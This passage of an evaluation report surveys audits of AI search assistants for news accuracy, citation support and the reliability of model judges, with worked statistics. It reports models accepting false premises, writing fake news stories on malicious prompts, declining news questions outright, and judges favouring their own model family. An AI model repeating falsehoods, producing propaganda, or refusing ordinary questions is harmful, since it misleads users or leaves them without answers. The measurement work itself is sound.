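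Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found a close link. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and six open-model configurations on facts that had changed after mid-February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. Every model received the same ten search results, which always included a page with the current fact. When the researchers asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. (They call such a citation "unfaithful", though they are measuring a conflict between the answer and the page, not whether the model used the page.)

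Their design makes the scores more likely to agree. Each answer has one fact to check, and because the pages are mostly current, an outdated answer will usually conflict with whatever the model cites. Pages that didn't mention the fact didn't count against the model. A wrong answer can also have a supporting source if the cited page is out of date. In August 2026, using its own web search, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It cited an old article on PayPal's website.

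### What drives truth and support apart

Much of the difference between these results comes from what the graders compared. Walters and colleagues checked a single fact both for truth and for conflict with its source, and the two scores were nearly the same. Oumi checked one fact for truth and about three claims for support, and the scores differed. Agnoli and colleagues compared a physician's list with an overview's statements and found no relationship.

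The scores for accuracy and source support would still differ if graders checked the same claims for both. A model can add a true fact that it learned in training, or that came from a page it retrieved but didn't link to, and the cited pages may not support that fact. Webb acknowledges that AI Overviews may use sources that Google doesn't show.

When a cited source supports a false claim, the source is bad or outdated. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) graded 761,495 citations from ten models with search and found that whether a source supported a claim was a poor indicator of whether the source was suitable. GPT-5 rarely cited unsuitable types of source (8.0% of citations) but often misrepresented what it cited (42.3%). A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources less often (12.3%) but chose unsuitable ones more often (30.1%). The researchers didn't score whether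 the answers were true.

An answer that misreads a good source is both false and unsupported. In one of the Times's examples, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated in its overview that there was no record of his induction. Checking whether the linked page supports the answer would catch this mistake.

A support score could therefore be a better guide to truth if graders separated claims that the cited page contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. A contradiction from a current page is a strong sign that an answer is wrong, as the outdated facts show, while the absence of a claim from a page is a much weaker sign. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports the two separately. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%, so most of the claims it counted as unsupported were unaddressed rather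 than contradicted.

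## How the choice of questions changes the error rate

In February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash got 4.4% of questions about the day's news wrong. In the same study, GPT-5 got 81% of questions wrong when each contained a small deliberate mistake, but only 12% of ordinary questions from the same days. Most of the gap between 4.4% and 81% therefore came from the questions rather than from GPT-5 being the weaker model.

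Error rates vary almost as much between studies. ChatGPT Search was completely wrong on 57% of the Tow Center's requests to identify a news article, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Assistants may have improved within a year, but comparing that figure with Gemini's 4.4% can't show it because the two tests set such different tasks.

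### Questions from the day's news

Both February figures come from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Stanford University. They repeated the same procedure every day for 14 days:

1. Software collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish.
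2. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the language of the articles. Each asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Four of the five options were plausible mistakes, such as a number close to the right one.
3. Six models answered the questions through their companies' APIs, with the companies' own web search switched on.
4. Software read the chosen letter from each reply. If it still couldn't find one after three retries, the reply counted as wrong.

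One question asked why NASA had cut short its first launch rehearsal for the Artemis II mission. The right answer was a hydrogen leak, and the wrong options included a helium problem and bad weather. In all there were 2,100 questions and 12,600 responses:

| Model | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
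| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These are good results for events only hours old. On an earlier benchmark based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems reached about 60% in 2022 and the low 80s in 2024. The order of the top systems means little, though, because Gemini 3 Flash beat Grok 4 by only 0.6 points and also wrote the questions.

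### Taking away the answer options

People don't normally give an assistant five answers to choose from. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without the options, and used three AI models to grade the free responses. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70% and 71%, depending on the grader, so the error rate more than doubled. The drop ranged from about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the models' ranking did not change.

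Lucky guesses explain only part of the rise from 71% to 87%. If a model knew 71% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 77% with five options (71 + 29/5). The other ten points probably come from the options themselves, which let a model rule out unlikely answers and show it which figures to search for. A free response such as "I could not find this" also counted as wrong, while the multiple-choice format pushed models to pick an answer.

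### Why the wrong answers were wrong

Three models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight classes by majority vote:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful (retrieval failure) | 38.8% |
| The model answered from a different source with different details (source divergence) | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
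| The model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Four smaller classes, such as misreading the source or confusing two people | 11.1% |

The first two classes make up 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main problem is finding the right page, because models seldom misread it once they have it. The shares are approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The classes also do not separate errors caused by the search engine from those caused by the model, which usually writes the search terms and chooses among the results.

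The source-divergence class also depends on treating the BBC as the standard of truth. When asked how many viewers the television series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures and chose "five million". This was counted as wrong because the BBC had written "about six million", though many readers would have preferred Grok's answer. If every source-divergence answer were accepted, the overall error rate would fall from 11.9% to 8.0%. Some of those answers were plainly wrong, so a fair figure is between the two.

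Different sources also help explain the low scores in Hindi, which averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site when answering Hindi questions. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. A model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

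The test may have exaggerated the Hindi gap. All the questions came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favor English pages. BBC Hindi also published more stories about local affairs, transport and education, which the models handled worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic made the gap smaller but didn't remove it.

### When the test publisher blocks AI companies

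The BBC restricts automated collection of its pages and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restriction. If a company complies, its model can't read the article behind a question and has to find the same detail elsewhere. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, and the other three models in 0.2% or less. The Gemini figures may be too low, because some Gemini links hide the final address. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok's lead reflects looser rules about collecting pages as much as better search.

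Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without citing the BBC, so most of the details were available elsewhere. But when a detail appeared only in the BBC article, a model that couldn't read it would find either nothing or a different figure, and those are the two most common types of error. Part of the 71.5% may therefore reflect whether models were allowed to read the BBC. The broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study avoided this problem by lifting their blocks during the test. Researchers who can't do that could draw questions from several publishers with different blocking policies and compare the results.

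### False premises

Real users misremember things, so Suzgun and colleagues also put a single false detail into each of 100 English questions. One question was what percentage of the Project 2025 policy plan the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53% but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. Models could avoid accepting the false detail by choosing a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer".

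| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct with a false premise | Flagged the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Between 88% and 96% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

The last two columns come from the same replies but rank the models differently. Claude flagged 78 false premises but chose the right option only 46 times, so at least 32 of its replies counted as wrong even though they warned the reader about the mistake. GPT-5 came last on both measures, and in 64 replies it accepted the false detail without comment.

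These results show a real weakness but not how often users encounter it. If one question in 20 contained such a mistake, GPT-5's error rate would rise from 12% to about 15%. If half of them did, it would be 47%. The general rule is

overall error rate = sum of (share of questions of each kind × error rate for that kind)

Every audit that mixes several kinds of question applies this rule, even if the researchers never chose the shares deliberately.

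### How NewsGuard reaches its headline figure

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a regular monitor of how chatbots handle false claims in the news. It usually takes ten claims and asks about each in three ways. Suppose a false rumor spread that a hotel chain had bought the Port Ellery lighthouse. The prompts might be:

- *Neutral*: "Has a hotel chain bought the Port Ellery lighthouse?"
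- *Leading*: "How much did the hotel chain pay for the Port Ellery lighthouse?"
- *Malicious*: "Write a breaking news story announcing the sale of the Port Ellery lighthouse."

In *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, Blachez (2026) reports how often the French company's free chatbot repeated false claims about the war in Iran in April 2026. It did so in response to one of ten neutral prompts in English, six of ten leading prompts and eight of ten malicious ones. The headline figure of "half the time" combines all three kinds of prompt, for a total of 15 of 30.

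The same answers can produce very different headlines:

| Mix of prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One-third of each kind, as in the headline | 50% |
| Half neutral, half leading | 35% |
| 80% neutral, 15% leading, 5% malicious | 21% |
| All neutral | 10% |

In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its mix of prompts on the grounds that some people start with false assumptions or want to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but not to average the results, because the failures differ. A chatbot that confirms a rumor to a curious reader has misinformed that reader. Writing a fake news story on request is a failure to prevent misuse, since the person who asked for it already knows it is fake.

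NewsGuard has since used a narrower mix of prompts at least once. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims that favored China. Their headline rates, 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin, exclude malicious prompts. The English rate is lower than NewsGuard's older figures, but the change in prompts could account for the entire difference.

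Combining criteria also changes the error rate. In a study by the company Forum AI, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

### The NPR test

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published the results of a test it had run with NewsGuard the month before. NPR's headline was that chatbots had done "surprisingly well". The test used one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread, but no malicious prompts. The six most popular chatbots in the US debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

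NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it began by answering correctly or challenging the false premise, analyzed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. It labeled replies that did only some of this "muddled" and counted them as failures. For example, Meta AI reported a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

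A debunk rate of three-quarters means a failure rate of about one-quarter, almost the same as the 24% that Lin and Blachez reported in English that July. The tests used different claims, chatbots and definitions of failure, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, readers would hardly guess from the two headlines that the rates were so close.

Chatbots did better than search engines in NPR's comparison, which counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed completely if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine did if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many failed answers still contained useful context.

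### What changed when chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard's best-known result comes from *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year, the chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
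| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The rate of false answers nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%, but the rate of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that a broader failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better depends on the penalty for a false answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a false answer loses L points, the average score was 0.51 − 0.18L in 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35L in 2025. The 2025 score is higher if L is below about 0.8. If L is 1, it is slightly lower, at 0.30 compared with 0.33.

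The choice of claims may matter even more. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that 11 chatbots gave false answers 28% of the time in June 2025. The rate was 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. The products are unlikely to have changed that much in three months, but the claims changed every time. The June claims included a rumor that a Chinese military cargo plane had flown to Iran. Six of the 11 chatbots repeated it, and the British newspaper *The Telegraph* had also published it. The rate rose 15 points between July and August, nearly as much as the 17 points it rose between August 2024 and August 2025, so comparing the two Augusts gives only weak evidence of a trend.

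### Repeated runs, location and interface

Audit results can also vary with when and how the questions are asked. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5%. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 responses.

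The lower rate doesn't show that NewsGuard was wrong. All 13 questions in the study's *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025) are neutral, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and only five came from NewsGuard. Reliable reports may also have appeared in the meantime, which NewsGuard gives as one reason later tests get different results. Such reports don't always help, since Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after writing about the false claims. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts. This matters because in their own study, all 34 responses that cited Pravda sites came from narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little.

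When asked the same question again, three of the chatbots gave conflicting answers only 3–4% of the time, but Gemini did so 17% of the time. Gemini repeated false claims in 13.5% of its responses. If those responses had been spread randomly across all the questions, two runs would have disagreed about 23% of the time (2 × 0.135 × 0.865). The actual rate was not far below that, so chance seems to have played a large part in whether a user got a false answer from Gemini.

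Gemini's rate was the same in both cities. But the researchers asked only in English, so this is little evidence of whether someone in Delhi would get better answers in Hindi than Suzgun and colleagues got from American servers.

The studies also used different interfaces. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary websites and, as they explain in *Additional methodological details* (2025), let each chatbot decide whether to search. Suzgun and colleagues used APIs with search enabled and, where they could, set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. They describe this as testing the products people use, but an API leaves out the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. In their published instructions, Anthropic tells Claude to warn users that its knowledge may be out of date, while xAI tells Grok that its knowledge is continuously updated. Such instructions could affect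 answers about today's news, though Suzgun and colleagues couldn't tell how much.

### How uncertain a small audit is

Le Chat's single failure on ten neutral prompts is the result most relevant to an ordinary user, and it is also very uncertain. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a share *p* of *n* answers is the Wilson interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

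Here *z* is 1.96, *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 10, which gives (0.100 + 0.192 ± 0.267)/1.384. The interval runs from about 2% to 40%, so Le Chat might mislead a neutral user on such claims very rarely or as often as two times in five. If NewsGuard had asked about 100 claims and Le Chat had repeated ten, the interval would be 6% to 17%.

The same problem affects rankings. NewsGuard named the chatbots for the first time when it published its August results in September 2025, and The Decoder reported false-answer rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude gave three false answers and Gemini gave five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

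Asking the same ten questions ten times would produce 100 answers, but it wouldn't narrow the interval as much as asking 100 different questions, because the answers would cover only ten claims. Alyukov and colleagues, for example, collected 416 responses to just 13 questions.

### Hard questions or typical ones

Hard questions are useful in practice because they expose more faults. A model that gets 5% of typical questions wrong would make only one or two mistakes on average in a 30-question audit, and about one such audit in five would have no mistakes. Hard questions also reveal differences between products that score similarly on ordinary ones. The four models that Suzgun and colleagues tested on false premises were at most 8 points apart on ordinary questions and 51 points apart on the altered ones. Developers can learn more from those failures than from another score of 95% on typical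 questions.

Rare questions can also matter. Suzgun and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If each user asked one question a week and one in 10,000 questions concerned a state-sponsored falsehood, there would be 80,000 such questions a week. Propagandists also choose subjects on which reliable information is scarce, so an average error rate for everyday questions could miss the harm they do.

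But the error rate on hard questions doesn't measure how often an assistant misleads its users, which is what most readers take an error rate to mean. Google's complaint about NPR's questions is fair in this respect, but Google is also best placed to say how rare such questions are. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Auditors could then draw a representative sample of questions to estimate the overall rate, and test hard questions separately. Without such data, auditors should publish a rate for each kind of question, so that readers can weight the rates by the kinds of questions they ask.

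### What an audit must report

For others to compare an audit with a different one, it needs to report at least:

- how the researchers chose the questions, and which ones they discarded
- where the reference answers came from, and whether the assistants were allowed to read that source
- the number of correct, wrong, muddled and declined answers for each kind of prompt and each language
- how many different claims the questions covered, and how often the researchers repeated each question
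- the product, version, subscription tier, date and location
- whether the researchers used the website or the API, and whether the assistant could search

Suzgun and colleagues have released their code, questions and results. NewsGuard offers researchers prompts on request, but Alyukov and colleagues complain that its March 2025 report did not include a full list of prompts or its grading rules.

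A later audit needs new questions, because companies may change how their systems respond to the released ones. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google updated some of its responses too. The two audits will be comparable only if the original researchers described their selection procedure precisely enough for others to follow it.

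## Whether language models can do the grading

In most large evaluations, a language model now grades the answers, mainly because of cost. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) put human labeling at about $15 an hour for roughly 15 examples. At that rate, having people grade the 761,495 citations that Seo and colleagues graded would have taken about 50,000 hours and cost more than $750,000.

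A model judge also applies the same instructions to every answer, and researchers can rerun it when a new product appears. But it can grade the same claim differently on a second run, and companies retire old models.

Model judges may make the same mistakes as the models they grade, favor their own writing, and change their verdicts when the instructions change. But people make mistakes too, so it is fairer to compare model judges with human graders than with perfect grading.

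### Three kinds of automatic grader

The simplest graders measure how much two texts overlap:

word overlap = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text

The Port Ellery answer includes the sentence "It stands 41 metres tall". A page with "It stands 31 metres tall" contradicts it but shares four of the six distinct words, for a score of 0.67. A page with "The tower's height is 41 metres" supports it but shares only two of nine, for a score of 0.22. Embedding methods handle paraphrase better because they turn texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. BERTScore, for example, does this word by word. But two sentences can be similar in meaning and still give different heights.

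The second kind is an entailment classifier, like the one that ALCE uses to check citations.

The third kind is a prompted language model, which receives the claim, the source and written instructions. In one TREC comparison, the organizers suggested that GPT-4o use the "according to" test and told it to reply with "full support", "partial support" or "no support".

### AttributionBench

Li and colleagues compared the second and third kinds in 2024. They took human-labeled claims from seven datasets, including Liu and colleagues' search answers, and reduced the labels to "supported" or "not supported". They kept equal numbers of each, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows macro-F1, the average of a grader's F-scores on supported and unsupported claims.

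| Grader | Four datasets with training examples | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (T5-XXL-TRUE) | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4, reasoning before it answers | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5, after training on the benchmark | 77.7% | 81.9% |

Only GPT-3.5 had been trained on the benchmark's own examples. GPT-4 did no better overall than a much smaller classifier, and no grader got above 62% on the claims from *ExpertQA*, which cover specialist subjects.

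Stricter instructions barely improved GPT-3.5's accuracy. Their main effect was fewer wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections. A new prompt can therefore change a product's support score even if neither the product nor the judge has improved.

Li and colleagues also read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw an obvious inference. For example, it took a passage about a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor. Another 27% arose because the annotators saw the whole web page while the model saw only an extract, so some of those verdicts may have been right for the text the model had.

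### What fails to carry over between datasets

These models are now obsolete, but the human labels are still useful. In June 2026, *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* used four of the datasets to test eight automatic scorers, including the overlap methods that AttributionBench left out. Ding and colleagues (not the team that studied citations and trust) also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge. They report the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading.

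| Source of the claims | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment classifier | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short answers) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Liu and colleagues' search answers | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

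The entailment classifier was the best of the eight scorers on short answers, but it was little better than chance on LFQA, where BERTScore did best. The same classifier did best on HAGRID, which also has long answers, so answer length alone doesn't explain the failure. Long evidence may be part of the cause, since LFQA's passages average about 320 words and HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations. But evidence length can't be the whole cause, because the classifier's scores still differed widely between datasets when the evidence was about the same length.

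A researcher might hope to avoid the problem by choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets. Ding and colleagues tried this by choosing on three datasets and testing on the fourth. On average, the chosen scorer fell 0.17 short of the best one for the new dataset. When AttributedQA was the new dataset, for instance, the rule picked BERTScore, which scored 0.69 when 0.90 was available. Using MiniCheck every time would have cost only 0.04. (MiniCheck is a classifier built for checking claims against documents.)

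Claude never scored close to chance, which is a good reason to prefer a prompted model on unfamiliar material. But it cost about 100 times as much to run, and it returned no usable score for 72 of its 480 claims. The software also cut each piece of evidence at 1,500 characters, so Claude probably never received the end of many LFQA passages, and its score on LFQA may be too low as a result.

### How often people agree with one another

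All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, although people often disagree. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 82.2% of their judgments and its own annotators on 86.1%.

Such percentages can mislead when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

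κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) follows a common convention in calling 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims, with a κ of 0.81. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommendation systems, two annotators agreed almost as often, on 93.3% of claims, but their κ was only 0.20. They marked nearly everything as at least partly supported, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. They disagreed most consistently about whether support was full or partial.

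Combining several people's labels can also make a model judge look better than it is. Suppose three people and a model each label claims correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of the people will agree on 68% of claims. The majority of the three is right 90% of the time, so the model will agree with the majority on 74%. The model then seems better than the people, although it is only as accurate as each of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested judges on descriptions of computer code and found that pooled labels often made them seem to match or surpass people in this way.

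### Human and model judges at TREC

TREC has made the largest direct comparisons of model and human grading on whether cited sources support an answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on 45 systems that answered questions from Bing's search logs. Both graded whether the first passage each sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support.

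On 22 topics the assessors worked without help, and their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of 6,742 cases. Based on the published counts, chance alone would have produced 34% agreement, so κ is about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient. It assigned "no support" to 18% of the sentences, compared with the assessors' 35%. On another 14 topics the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the labels may have helped the assessors notice evidence, or the assessors may have deferred to the model.

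The two sets of grades ranked the systems much more consistently. A standard measure for rankings is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation between people's and GPT-4o's judgments was above 0.79, which means that they put nearly 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order. If a judge is about equally lenient toward every system, its errors on individual sentences largely cancel out in a ranking.

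Thakur and colleagues then had another person review 537 of the disagreements. On the topics that the assessors had graded without help, the reviewer agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessors 31%. If the reviewer was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the assessors about 70%.

That result is encouraging for model judges, but it depends on one reviewer's standards. In these disputed cases, about half of the assessors' labels were "no support", about half of GPT-4o's were "partial support" and half of the reviewer's were "full support". A generous reviewer will tend to side with the more generous of two judges. Still, both GPT-4o and the assessors made plain mistakes in the examples. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or treated police and security specialists as the same. Assessors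 overlooked evidence in the middle of a passage and occasionally accepted a claim that wasn't in it, perhaps because they already believed the claim.

The 2025 round used longer questions and an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the judge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again reports strong agreement between the model and the assessors on the ranking of systems, and calls the model a reliable surrogate for that purpose. The model was more lenient than the assessors, and more so toward some systems than others. Counting partial support as half, the assessors gave one system a weighted citation precision of 0.78 and another 0.49, while the model gave them 0.82 and 0.80. By weighted recall, the second system ranked 17th out of more than 50 on the assessors' scores and 6th on the model's. A ranking that is good overall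 can therefore be badly wrong about the two products a reader wants to compare. The assessors covered only 17 questions, so some of their scores may also be off.

TREC is testing automated judges in its 2026 Auto-Judge exercise. Teams receive the answers from all the systems in a track and predict each system's score, for comparison with manual grading. Submissions closed in October.

### Shared errors and favoritism

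Researchers often check one judge against another, but their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if both make the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 claims. The two models agreed closely with each other (κ of 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). When Thakur and colleagues added Llama 3.1 as another judge of the disputed TREC cases, it agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors. The human labels may be wrong in some of these cases, but agreement between the models isn't enough to show that they are.

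Favoritism is harder to measure. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate in checking citations from the new Bing, but cautioned that GPT-4 had also written the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several later studies in which judges favored models from their own family. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better, so a preference alone doesn't prove bias.

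The risk also depends on the task. A judge that picks the better of two answers can be influenced by style. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that four model judges favored answers with more varied citations, and more strongly than people did, although the models couldn't open the sources. Style is less likely to influence a judge that compares an answer with a reference answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), such a judge matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. Even then, the errors may all be in the same direction. The judge in *The RAT* (2026), GPT-4o mini, recognized most good results but also passed many bad ones, so it overstated success rates.

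### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct its overall result. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly supported claims that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The claims it accepts are a mixture of right and wrong acceptances:

share accepted = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

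Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges:

true rate = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge marks 60% of claims as supported, accepts 95% of the truly supported ones and rejects 80% of the unsupported ones. The true rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.75, or about 53%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 533 would be supported and 467 unsupported. The judge would accept about 507 of the supported claims and 93 of the unsupported ones, for a total of 600.

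Both error rates are estimated from claims that people have labeled, so they are uncertain too. If people had labeled only 100 unsupported claims, the true specificity could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and the corrected rate from 48% to 58%. The uncertainty grows as the denominator shrinks. For a judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share accepted becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected rate.

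### When the judge's errors differ between products

Using one set of error rates for all the products saves labeling, but it works only if the judge is equally accurate on each. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) explicitly makes this kind of assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers and applied them to 65,704 pairs.

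Suppose sources support 53% of the claims from each of two assistants. On the first assistant's claims, the judge has the error rates above and accepts 60%. The second assistant paraphrases its sources so smoothly that the judge rejects only 60% of its unsupported claims instead of 80%, and so accepts 69% of its claims overall. If researchers apply the first assistant's error rates to both, the corrected figures are 53% and 66%. The correction widens the gap from 9 points to 12, even though the true rates are the same.

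This has happened with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two small models' answers to biology exam questions. Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, while guessing would give 1.00.

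Fiedler ranked the models correctly with a method called PPI++, which uses separate human labels for each model. It starts with the accuracy that people found in a labeled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's grades for the other answers and its grades for the sample. The adjustment gets little weight if the judge is poor. The method still overestimated Gemma's lead, putting it at 14.9 points.

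Models that judge whether a source supports a claim can be this weak on difficult material. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 matched about 90% of the human labels on AttributedQA but only about 60% on ExpertQA. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, 60% accuracy means sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.20.

### What researchers should label and report

Researchers who compare products should therefore have people label a random sample of claims from each one. Even a small sample can expose a serious fault. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, which compares two ways of answering from research documents, had people check 50 claims from each system. For 14 of one system's claims, both annotators found support where the automatic scorer had found none. In all 14 cases, the software had cut off the passage, so the scorer received only part of it. Applying the same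 correction to both systems would not have accounted for this, because the fault affected one system much more than the other.

Estimating a judge's error rates takes more labels. If 20% of a product's claims are unsupported, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 40 of them. A judge that rejects 32 of those 40 has a measured specificity of 80%, but the true figure could be between about 65% and 90%. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) used a sample of 200 and found that human labels changed its two main results by no more than two points. This is reassuring for that study, but other judges and datasets need their own checks. Oumi's hand check of 25 accurate overviews was much too small to estimate error rates.

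At least two people should label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict, and the report should state how closely their labels agreed before anyone resolved the differences. Using a judge from a different company than the products reduces the risk of favoritism, but not the risk that the judge and the products make the same errors.

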